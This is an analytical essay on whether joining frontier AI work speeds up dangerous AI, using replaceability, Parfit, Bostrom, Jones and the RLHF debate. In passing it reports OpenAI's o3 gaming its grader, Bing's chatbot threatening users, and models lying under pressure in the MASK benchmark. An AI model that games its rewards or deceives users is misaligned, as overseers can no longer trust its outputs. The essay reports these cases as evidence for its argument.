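### When people are not the bottleneck

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a company's chips already run day and night, a new researcher's experiments displace someone else's, and progress speeds up only if the new experiments are better. Koehler and colleagues make a similar point about hospitals, where the value of an extra doctor depends on how scarce doctors are relative to nurses and equipment. A company that fails to fill a post might also spend the salary on chips, which would partly replace the missing person.

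In the example, a shortage of computing power would make progress depend less on the number of researchers. If progress were proportional to that number raised to the power of 0.1, instead of 0.5 (the square root), one extra person would speed AI up by about 16 minutes over three years, and 0.3 of a person by about 5 minutes. Someone who supplies chips would matter more, which fits the finding by Mertens and colleagues that compute explained most of the performance of frontier models. Someone with unusually good judgement about which experiments to run would also matter more, because the company would learn more from each chip.

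If AI systems do much of the research, most individuals matter less, but the few who improve or direct those systems matter a good deal more. For example, if AI systems do the work of 90,000 researchers alongside the 10,000 humans, an ordinary person is one in 100,000, and even adding a whole extra person speeds AI up by only 8 minutes over three years. But a person who makes all the automated researchers just 0.1% more productive adds the equivalent of 90 people, which speeds AI up by about 12 hours over the same period.

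Safety researchers compete for the same chips as capability researchers, and AI systems can take over some safety work too. If a shortage of chips means that one person's capability work makes almost no difference, the same may be true of their safety work.

### The same standard for harm and good

When 80,000 Hours withdrew its earlier advice, it described two opposite mistakes. Some people take a harmful job and ignore the harm because someone else would have done it, while others ignore the good they could do at a valuable organisation for the same reason. The first mistake is tempting, and someone who makes only that one can justify almost any job. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good*, a critique of MacAskill's advice on careers in finance, observes that people can feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for the harm, because they share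 that responsibility with others.

The remedy is a symmetry rule. Whoever calls themselves replaceable when counting harm must apply the same standard to the good they do.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a job at a frontier company appears to lower the risk of catastrophe by 12 chances in a billion through safety work and to raise it by 10 through the speed-up. Before any adjustment, the net benefit is 2. If the person applies a replaceability factor of 0.3 to the harm alone, the harm falls to 3 and the net benefit rises to 9. If they apply it consistently to both sides, the net benefit is 3.6 − 3, or 0.6, so the one-sided calculation makes the job look fifteen times as good.

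The rule requires the same test for the harm and the good, but the answers can differ. Engineers with general skills can move easily between AI and other industries, which suggests a low factor for capability work. Many safety researchers care strongly about their subject and would not readily leave it, which suggests a higher factor for safety work. A person who could defend 0.3 for the harm and 0.8 for the good would get a net benefit of 9.6 − 3, or 6.6. MacAskill argues this way when he gives a reason why Sophie's donations are harder to replace than her engineering.

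Weighting the good and the harm differently is much harder to defend when both come from the same piece of work, as some people say of training models on human feedback. If one researcher had stayed out and a colleague had produced the same method a month later, the safety benefit and the speed-up in AI progress would both have come a month later.

Anyone who counts the runner-up's later work when Ana takes a safety job also has to count it when she takes a capability job. If Ana takes a safety job and the runner-up does equally useful safety work elsewhere, she has added a whole safety researcher. Likewise, she has added a whole capability researcher if she takes a capability job and the runner-up does capability work elsewhere.

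### Small shares of a great harm

Many people would round 24 minutes down to nothing. The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this habit in a 1975 lecture on the excuse "It makes no difference whether or not I do it". In the essay's Polish translation, *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), 100 armed bandits raid a village where 100 people are eating lunch, and each bandit takes one villager's meal. A week later they come back with moral qualms. Each plate holds 100 beans, and nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit takes one bean from every plate. They leave "pleased to have done no harm" (English original, quoted in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting*, 2013), but the villagers have lost all 10,000 beans, as before.

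Glover concludes that when a harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a fraction of it, even if nobody could notice that fraction. He calls this the principle of divisibility. It doesn't apply to outcomes with a sharp boundary, such as election results, where a vote matters only if it changes who wins. The date on which powerful AI arrives is a matter of degree, so a difference of 24 minutes counts in full. A catastrophe is more like an election, since it either happens or it doesn't. But nobody knows where the boundary lies, so each contribution has some small chance of crossing it, and that chance counts under the principle of expected value.

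*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a similar case. A thousand torturers each used to turn a switch a thousand times on one victim, causing severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns each of the thousand victims' switches once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks each acts just as wrongly as before.

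Parfit offers two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. The first is that each adds a tiny amount of pain to a thousand people, which is a great deal in total. The second is that each knowingly belongs to a group that together causes great suffering. Parfit prefers the second, because some people deny that an unnoticeable pain can be a harm. The choice between them matters less for AI, because a small increase in the chance of killing eight billion people is a harm on either view.

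Parfit makes the same point about doing good. If a thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart for a thousand thirsty men, each person ought to pour, even though one pint gives each man only a thousandth of a pint. A safety researcher can therefore count even a minute reduction in risk, just as the capability researcher has to count the harm.

The bandit and torturer examples don't refute the claim that someone else would do it. The villagers keep 100 beans if one bandit stays at home, but none if another is waiting to take his place. Glover treats this as a separate excuse, made by a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons, and thinks the best reply is to look at the side effects. The scientist could do something more useful instead, and refusing on principle might make the work less respectable among colleagues. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly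 may become more deceitful in the rest of their life. But Glover admits that side effects won't always be enough, for example if the scientist is obscure, has a family to support and can't find other work.

Parfit's answer is to consider what people do together as well as what each does alone. If each of the 10,000 researchers in the example claims to have sped up progress by 24 minutes, these amounts add up to about 164 days. Yet together they are responsible for three years of progress, because there would have been none without them. Part of the gap comes from diminishing returns and part from replaceability. Each researcher can truthfully say that someone else would have done most of their work, but this would no longer be true if the other researchers and the people waiting to replace them all refused to do it.

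For someone deciding alone, 24 minutes is still the right figure for a cost-benefit calculation, because their refusal won't make the others refuse. Someone who could persuade a hundred colleagues to leave with them would need a different figure. On some moral views, joining the group would be objectionable however small the figure.

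## What it costs to bring powerful AI forward in time

A speed-up does harm if the lost time would have made the arrival of powerful AI safer. Researchers would have had longer to find faults in AI systems, and governments would have had longer to pass laws or reach agreements. For a small speed-up, the cost is:

*Added risk = days gained × risk that one more day would have removed*

Suppose, using invented figures, that delaying powerful AI by a year would cut the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 18%. A day of delay would then cut it by 2/365 of a percentage point, or about 55 in a million. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it might be negative, since some kinds of delay could increase the risk.

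### What a day buys

Extra time lets safety researchers do more work, and there may be more of them each year. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* puts the historical growth of effective altruism, a movement that funds and staffs much of this research, at 10–25% a year. If safety research grew by 20% a year for a decade, the tenth year would supply about a fifth of the decade's work. Bringing powerful AI forward by a year from the end of that decade would remove that fifth, which is about twice an average year's work. But researchers tend to solve the easiest problems first, so the last year's work may achieve less per person.

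Governments also need time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues, for example, that supporting candidates for junior political offices is more useful if powerful AI arrives in 2035 or 2045, because some of them will have reached higher office by then. It also predicts that building a strong AI safety field in China would take a long time. A single day will seldom determine whether a law or treaty takes effect before a dangerous system appears, but the small chance that it will matters too.

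None of this happens automatically. If researchers cannot study the relevant models and governments do nothing, a year's delay may remove very little risk.

### Why it matters when the time falls

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that time is most valuable once a dangerous system exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Until developers can build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most mental work, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which lessons will carry over. After that, they can test the real system and use it to help with their research.

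Bostrom therefore expects safety progress to be very fast for the first weeks or months after AGI becomes possible, and fast for about another year. He expects it then to slow to roughly its earlier pace for several years, and eventually to become very slow. He recommends being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before deploying it.

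If a researcher helps the field reach its next milestone 24 minutes sooner, and progress then returns to its old pace, every later milestone also comes 24 minutes sooner. The interval between the first dangerous system and its deployment stays the same, so people lose 24 minutes in which to recruit researchers and pass laws, but no time with the most dangerous models. A contribution that speeds up progress during that critical period does more harm.

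In an invented example, a year of safety work early on reduces risk by 1 percentage point, and a year just before deployment reduces it by 10. A contribution that brings AGI forward by ten days but allows a two-day longer pause before deployment would then reduce the risk overall, because the two extra days reduce it as much as twenty early days would, and only ten early days are lost.

But reaching AGI sooner doesn't make anyone pause once they have it, and by then competition may be fiercer and profits larger. In *AI pause: the case for ASAP*, the researcher Katja Grace argues that society should practise pausing, because a pause now would make later pauses much more likely and it would be a mistake to attempt something so important for the first time when it matters most. Grace adds that by the time people are confident that models are dangerous, it will be very late to begin. If Grace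 is right, an early pause has a benefit that Bostrom's phases leave out.

### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as idle computing power, that builds up during a slowdown and allows a sudden jump later. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* considers a worldwide five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities. Chips would keep improving during the ban, so companies could train much larger models as soon as it ended, and capability might rise extremely fast. Safety researchers would have less time with each new generation of models, and AI Impacts points out that society would have less time to get used to them.

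The jump could be large. A commenter on *Against "argument from overhang risk"* considers a three-year pause during which a chip maker releases three new generations of graphics chips, each four times as good as the last. The same money would then buy 64 times as much computing power (4 × 4 × 4).

AI Impacts looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none, which is some reason, though perhaps not a strong one, to doubt that a large jump would follow a pause in AI. *Cruxes for overhang*, also from AI Impacts, doubts that good historical comparisons exist, because they would need an input like training compute that kept growing until something outside the industry stopped its use. It adds that overhang doesn't matter if limits on training are stable and companies can't evade them, because there is then no sudden release. Chips also improve partly because AI companies pay for them,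 so a long pause might slow that improvement.

A pause may help even if there is an overhang. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that overhang would make a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it would make a pause less helpful than it looks. Suppose a pause adds 12 months of early time and the catch-up afterwards removes 4 months of late time. Powerful AI then arrives 8 months later than it would have without the pause. The pause raises risk overall only if a late month reduces it more than three times as much as an early month does.

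The overhang argument applies better to bans on training than to one person's career. When a researcher turns down a job, the company keeps its chips running, so hardly any unused computing power builds up. An investor can more plausibly claim to reduce overhang, because funding larger training runs today leaves less room for a sudden increase later, but the same money also pays for more chips.

### Other dangers and the lead of careful developers

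Powerful AI might help prevent nuclear war or engineered pandemics, so delaying it could leave people exposed to those dangers for longer. Bostrom also points out that a pause would prolong the dangers from existing AI systems, which better AI could help control.

*A simple model of AI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighs these continuing dangers against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. In Bostrom's summary, the best time to launch is when the proportional gain in safety from waiting has fallen to the level of the background risk. Suppose, for illustration, that the launch has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year. Each year of waiting then lowers the 80% chance of success by 0.1% of its value, or 0.08 percentage points. A delay that cut AI risk by 2 points a year would gain 25 times as much as it lost.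 The case for hurrying therefore depends on background dangers being very large or progress in safety being very slow. Some of the background dangers, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, would also grow more slowly if AI did.

Another argument is that speeding up a careful developer gives it a longer lead over its rivals, which it can later use to pause for testing. Bostrom finds this sort of pause relatively attractive because it needs no new government powers and ends when a competitor catches up. Slowing every developer and slowing only the leaders can have opposite effects on that lead. *Slowing AI crunch time* says that a temporary ban on training runs above 10²⁵ operations would let trailing companies catch up, whereas a higher price for computing power would slow all companies to a similar degree.

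A lead reduces risk only if the company keeps it and then uses it. Rivals may copy the company's methods or raise more money in response, and Bostrom estimates that current leads are only a few months. If a researcher speeds up a careful company by a day and its competitors by half a day, the company's lead grows by half a day, but the whole field reaches powerful AI sooner.

### Jones on growth and extinction

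The wealth and medicine that earlier AI might bring could be worth some danger. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI system that raises everyone's consumption by a proportion *g* for each year it runs, but has a probability *δ* of killing everyone in that year. Running it for another year is worthwhile as long as:

*δ × v < g*

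Here *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000, judging by how much people will pay to avoid small risks of death, and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so *v* is about 6. If AI adds 10% to consumption and has a 1% chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 1% × 6, or 6% of a year's consumption. The 10% gain is larger, so the AI should keep running. If the chance is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, so society should shut the AI down at once. Jones stresses that these risk figures are made up.

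As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. How fast it rises depends on *γ* (gamma), which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption declines. If *γ* is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. With a 1% yearly risk, Jones finds that society should then run the AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times as rich, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way. If *γ* is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

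In a second model, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting for different benefits.

| Benefit of AI | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
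| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

Infinite wealth would justify only a 7.1% risk when *γ* is 2, because well-being then has a ceiling and an average American is already six-sevenths of the way there. Infinite wealth would add the last seventh, which would justify a risk of about 14% if people's consumption would otherwise never grow. But after allowing for the lower weight Jones gives to later years, ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, so the threshold falls to about 7%.

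Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than faster growth does. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does. The 10% median risk in the AI Impacts survey is about twice what is acceptable in Jones's model for faster growth alone if *γ* is 2, but well below what is acceptable if AI also halves the death rate.

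However, these thresholds come from comparing using AI with never using it. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while safety work lowers the risk. Houlden (2024), in an extension also titled *‘The AI Dilemma’*, added the option of pausing, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing can be optimal.

AI's benefits may be large enough to justify a substantial risk but too small to justify taking that risk a year sooner. Jones's figures give a rough estimate of what is lost by waiting. If *γ* is 2 and AI brings 10% growth but doesn't lengthen lives, starting a year late would reduce the value of the future by about 0.2%, so a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by more than 0.2 percentage points. If AI also halved the death rate, the delay would have to cut the risk by more than about 0.65 points.

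### Bostrom on deaths during a delay

Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are alive now, leaving future generations aside. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths by curing diseases and reversing ageing. If everyone had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years, compared with an average of about 40 remaining years today. If the alternative is never to build superintelligence, launching it increases life expectancy whenever:

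*(1 − chance that everyone dies) × 1,400 > 40*

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the remaining 40, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety improves. In the simplest version, the waiting time that maximises life expectancy is:

*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

Here *p* is the risk of launching today and *r* is the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is *m₀* before superintelligence and *m₁* after a successful launch, and *ln* is the natural logarithm. If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best wait is about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and about nine years for a starting risk of 50%.

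In more complicated versions of Bostrom's model, giving less weight to distant years usually lengthens the best wait before launch, while expecting a better quality of life after launch shortens it. People who are old, ill or poor gain more from an early launch than people who are young and comfortable. When Bostrom includes a burst of safety progress after AGI is built, the best plan is often to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in many cases to reach that point faster.

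The same formula shows how much risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 2.5% chance of dying during a year's wait. If the launch has an 80% chance of going well, the wait must lower the risk of a bad launch by 2.5% × 80%, or 2 percentage points, to break even. A small adjustment for the remaining mortality reduces this to 1.9, so the invented 2 points a year used above is almost exactly enough.

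But a 2.5% death rate would mean 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8 billion. About 170,000 people die each day, which is roughly 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the population. Bostrom's constant rate gives a sensible average lifespan, but it makes the next year look about three times as deadly as it is. With the actual death rate, a short delay would break even if it reduced the risk by roughly 0.55 percentage points a year. This weakens Bostrom's argument for hurrying considerably, though it still has force for anyone who thinks a year's delay would reduce the risk by only 0.1 or 0.2 points.

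### Short delays and future generations

A delay of a few years would preserve most of the benefit for most people. At the present death rate, about 310 million people would die during a five-year delay, or 4% of those alive today. The other 96% could still receive treatments developed with AI, if the AI worked and the delay ended. Those 310 million deaths are an enormous loss, but a delay that cut the chance of AI killing all 8 billion people by 5 percentage points would avoid 400 million expected deaths.

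Some delays last much longer than planned. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* contrasts the brief 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research with bans on human cloning that may never end. Bostrom worries that a pause on AI could become permanent in the same way. This is a serious objection to some pause policies, but it hardly applies to one person turning down a job, since that can't stop AI for good.

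Counting future generations strengthens the case for waiting. Extinction would prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing, while a short delay would do them almost no harm. If the future would otherwise contain 100 times as many people as are alive today (an invented and possibly very low figure), counting them equally would make extinction about 100 times as bad. In earlier work, from 2003, Bostrom showed that even very long delays could be worthwhile from this perspective if they lowered existential risk.

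Jones finds that if AI makes people richer but not longer-lived, giving more weight to the future pushes the acceptable risk towards zero. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because all later generations would live longer too. But the choice is again between AI now and no AI ever. If the same AI could arrive a few years later and more safely, those generations would still get nearly all of their extra years.

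The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to Bostrom's decision to leave future people out. He also points out in *Full speed ahead!* that many living people care about what happens after they die, and that few would accept a large chance of human extinction in exchange for a thousand-year life. Jan Kulveit makes a similar point in an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, giving the example of parents who want their children to have happy lives. Another commenter observes that Bostrom's reasoning would have required earlier generations to risk everything for a slim chance of immortality.

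Bostrom replied there that the paper examines one moral perspective and doesn't claim that this perspective is correct overall. Others defended it by arguing that people act as if they care much more about their living relatives than their distant descendants. That is probably true, but extinction can still be much worse than 8 billion separate deaths, because there could be so many descendants that giving each even a small weight would matter.

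### The cost of 24 minutes

The thousandth engineer in the earlier example speeds AI up by 24 minutes, or 0.000045 years. If a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the engineer raises that risk by 0.000045 × 0.02, or about 0.9 in a million. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, the engineer's work causes about 7,200 expected deaths. All the inputs except the population are invented, and the result would be half as large if half of humanity survived.

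| Risk removed by a year's delay | Risk added by 24 minutes | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 4.5 in a million | 36,000 |
| 2 percentage points | 0.9 in a million | 7,200 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.09 in a million | 720 |
| −1 percentage point | −0.45 in a million | −3,600 |

For the founder, whose speed-up was 16 days, the middle assumption of 2 points gives about 7 million expected deaths.

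Someone who accepts Bostrom's hopes for medicine can subtract the deaths that earlier AI would prevent from the expected deaths it would cause. About 2,800 people die every 24 minutes. If superintelligence would end all such deaths and has an 80% chance of going well, bringing it forward by 24 minutes saves about 2,200 expected lives. The net result is a loss of about 5,000 lives if a year's delay lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, but a gain of about 1,500 if it lowers the risk by only 0.2 points.

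A negative value, as in the last row, means that delay makes catastrophe more likely, perhaps because of an overhang or because a less careful developer would take the lead. The engineer's 24 minutes would then save 3,600 expected lives, before counting any safety work or medical benefit. If the reason is overhang or danger from other sources, a speed-up at almost any company, even a careless one, should also make catastrophe less likely. Someone who thinks that only their own company's progress makes the world safer is relying on the company's lead over its rivals and on how it will use that lead.

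## When safety work also speeds up AI

Safety researchers can speed AI up too. If customers won't buy a model because it ignores their instructions, and a safety team teaches it to follow them, the model becomes both easier to control and a better product. The capability side effect is how much closer safety work brings powerful AI. Anyone considering a safety job has to subtract the harm from that speed-up from the good the work does.

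### How the side effect arises

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that companies can't make good use of systems they can't control, whether to serve customers or to automate research. Unsolved alignment problems may therefore hold capability back, and solving one could speed it up. An essay from Reboot makes the commercial version of this point, describing the field's work as "building a product that people will pay for". The revenue then helps buy the next generation of chips.

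The information that safety research produces can also speed up AI. One respondent to *Expert Survey* (2025) worried that research on predicting new abilities would also help people create them, and that this could cancel the safety benefit. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research*, a critique of safety jobs at frontier companies, adds that a report on a dangerous ability may inspire colleagues to build it. It also warns that a reputation for safety helps a company recruit idealistic capability researchers.

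But safety work sometimes slows a company down. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If the company raised safety research to 6% by cutting capability research to 49%, capability research would have 2% less computing power than before. If it took the extra computing power from customers instead, capability research would continue at full pace, but the company would lose some sales.

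### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known example of a capability side effect is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A typical version for language models works like this:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the company trains a model to imitate them.
2. The model writes several answers to each new request, and people choose the ones they prefer.
3. The company trains a second network, the reward model, to predict those choices. If it gives two answers the scores r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)). An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win about 73% of the time.
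4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that its answers score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

The reward model can score millions of answers that nobody has time to read. But it has learned what people approve of, and people sometimes approve of things that are false or bad for them.

Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 on training AI models with human judgements of their actions. He thought this was the simplest plausible way to align AI, though it would probably run into trouble eventually because people can't reliably judge the work of systems far more capable than themselves. At the time, most researchers dismissed the idea because human judgements cost too much, so they took little interest in its deeper problems. A working version would let them study real failures. It would also supply parts for more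 ambitious methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

The team finished its first project on language models in 2019. OpenAI later applied the method to its products, including ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 and had about 100 million monthly users within two months. Critics then asked whether a safety project had started a race.

Christiano replied in a post in early 2023 that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' profits. He argued that simpler methods, such as imitating good answers, worked nearly as well, and that other companies would have adopted RLHF once it became commercially important. He also thought avoiding it would have created an overhang, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more abruptly.

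Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had advanced AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft, and that most of its success came from RLHF. Christiano objected that it was unreasonable to credit one product with so much when OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, better chips and the transformer had also influenced investment. If every cause got that much credit, the shares would add up to far more than the whole.

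Christiano later found a partial defence of Habryka's figure. When causes are independent, their variances add, and each variance is the square of that cause's typical effect. So if investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each account for a swing of $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100².

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less once Habryka explained that total AI investment in 2023, including spending inside large technology companies, was probably $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would be a rise of 2–5%. Christiano guessed that such a rise would bring powerful AI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment, because more of it would go directly towards AGI, and that ChatGPT might also have made the race much worse.

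Long after writing the post, and partly in response to Habryka's comments, Christiano added a footnote with a self-described wild guess that Christiano's work on RLHF and early language models had perhaps sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent between 2017 and 2020, and brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

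The table shows what these guesses would cost if a year's delay cut the risk by 2 percentage points, the invented figure used earlier.

| Guess | Speed-up | Added risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work | A few days (here, 3) | 0.016 |
| Christiano, on a lasting 2–5% rise in investment | 1–2 weeks | 0.04–0.08 |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.04–0.15 |
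| Habryka, on ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.3–0.6 |

The first row covers one person's contribution, while the others cover the effects of a product many people built. Even so, three days would add about 164 in a million to the chance of catastrophe, or 1.3 million expected deaths if the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people. RLHF would need to have done a great deal of good to outweigh that.

Habryka also accused RLHF's defenders of inconsistency. When they discussed its harm, he said, they claimed others would have developed it anyway, but when they discussed its benefit, they claimed it might not have happened without them. Another commenter argued that Christiano's contribution was roughly neutral if others would have done the work anyway, and harmful if they wouldn't have.

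Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters even if somebody would have done it eventually. Safety researchers had RLHF years before it was worth much commercially, so they could begin on the next problem, and companies would have developed RLHF themselves by the time they needed it. This is a coherent reason to treat the safety benefit differently from the speedup, but it depends on safety researchers having used the early years well and companies having been able to catch up quickly.

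The first of these looks doubtful on Christiano's own account. Christiano had expected debate and related methods to start working on medium-sized versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, but was off by about two orders of magnitude, so most of the follow-up work had to wait for larger models. Christiano acknowledged that researchers could have postponed RLHF and studied methods that worked at small scale in the meantime.

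The evidence on the second is mixed. When ChatGPT came out, Habryka knew of no other company with its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot insulted and threatened users. Some observers guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, and Habryka took its behavior as a sign that the alternatives to RLHF weren't good enough for a commercial product. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since other models without RLHF behaved better. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it.

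Reinforcement learning has since become a main route to new abilities, although reasoning models rely more on problems with checkable answers than on human preferences. This makes the side effect of early work on reinforcement learning for language models harder to dismiss, but doesn't show by how many days RLHF itself sped up AI. On the benefit side, according to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), humans arguably can no longer supervise AI reliably, yet alignment has kept improving. RLHF seems not to have been the dead end it could have been. Researchers have also been able to study the kind of failure Christiano expected, such as the growing tendency of OpenAI's o3 to do whatever it predicted its grader would reward.

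Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a harsher view of the whole field in *What just happened?* (2026), arguing that alignment researchers played a "major role" in advancing AI over the past decade and that the distinction between alignment and capability research lost most of its meaning as a result. In the discussion of Ngo's companion retrospective of the same title, one reader asked what the balance would have been if nobody had publicly attempted alignment research. Another suggested that capability was easier to advance than alignment, so no available strategy might have done much better. Ngo has good evidence that safety-minded people sped AI up, but it is much harder to establish that the world would be safer if they had stayed away.

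### Attempts to measure the side effect

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether more capable AI models also do better on tests that companies and researchers present as measures of safety. They gave 26 chat models a dozen tests of general ability, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They combined the results into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the differences between the models, and then compared it with the models' results on the safety tests.

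| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

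For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues therefore concluded that the first three safety tests mostly measure capability, and that a company could present a larger model as a safety advance because it scored better on them, which they call safetywashing. More capable models did worse on the last two tests, so a company can't count on scaling to fix those problems.

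These correlations show whether capability raises safety scores, but they don't show whether safety work raises capability. For example, a researcher could raise a model's TruthfulQA score without making it any better at mathematics. A high correlation is still a warning, because the easiest way to raise the safety score may be to make the whole model more capable.

Later work has found safety-relevant behaviour that scale doesn't fix. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by finding out what a model believes, then pressuring it to say something else. Across 27 models, accuracy had an 87.3% correlation with training compute, but larger models were not reliably more honest, and none of the leading models tested was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) found that models which do well on one alignment behaviour tend to do well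 on others, as with capability tests. This suggests that researchers may be able to improve alignment across the board, although it doesn't show that they can do so without also speeding up AI.

The results also depend on which models and scoring rules researchers choose. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied R-Judge, a test of how well models spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. When they averaged each model's accuracy on safe and unsafe records, the result had a correlation of 0.71 with scores on a general knowledge test, but accuracy on safe records alone had a correlation of 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 in their first nine models, before they added eleven more. Ren and colleagues' sample was not much larger, so their exact percentages may not hold for current models.

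A more direct approach is to apply a safety method and measure capability before and after. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI systems to develop fixes for ten known faults, and checked that the fixed models hadn't lost ability in mathematics, college-level knowledge or following instructions. Checks like these could also detect an immediate gain, but not whether customers would pay more for the model or what the company would do with the money. For a method like RLHF, those later effects probably account for most of the speedup, and estimates of them are still much like the guesses Christiano and Habryka exchanged.

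### What one more safety researcher adds

But a safety researcher at a frontier company may be able to do work that would be difficult elsewhere. Christiano expects most effective safety research to happen on systems close to being dangerous, because those systems can show the failures that matter. Frontier companies will have these systems first.

However, safety teams may not get the access they expect. OpenAI publicly promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. According to 80,000 Hours, the team reportedly didn't get it. Several senior members left in spring 2024, citing a lack of support, and OpenAI then dissolved the team.

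The value of strong models for safety research doesn't mean that researchers should want them sooner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if companies develop models twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to use each one before the next replaces it.

Researchers can also develop methods that other companies copy. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out safety measures for increasingly dangerous models, influenced similar policies at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A safety method can do far more good at three companies than at one. But any speedup it brings to AI development spreads too, and a company may keep its most useful findings secret.

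Influence over releases is even less certain. A safety team that finds a serious fault may persuade managers to delay a model or restrict its use. 80,000 Hours considers the chance to influence a company's culture or decisions a bonus, and advises against taking a job mainly for that reason.

How much one more researcher adds also depends on how many there already are. In 2023, *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* cited an estimate of 300 full-time technical safety researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's roughly 400 staff were on its scalable alignment team. One more person could matter a lot in a field that small. As the field grows, the best projects are more likely to be taken already.

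Researchers disagree about how much useful alignment work is left. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work, believing current methods would be enough. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the field is only 10–20% of the way to solving alignment and should more than double its growth rate. Someone who agrees with Garriga-Alonso should expect much less benefit from another safety job than someone who thinks most of the work remains.

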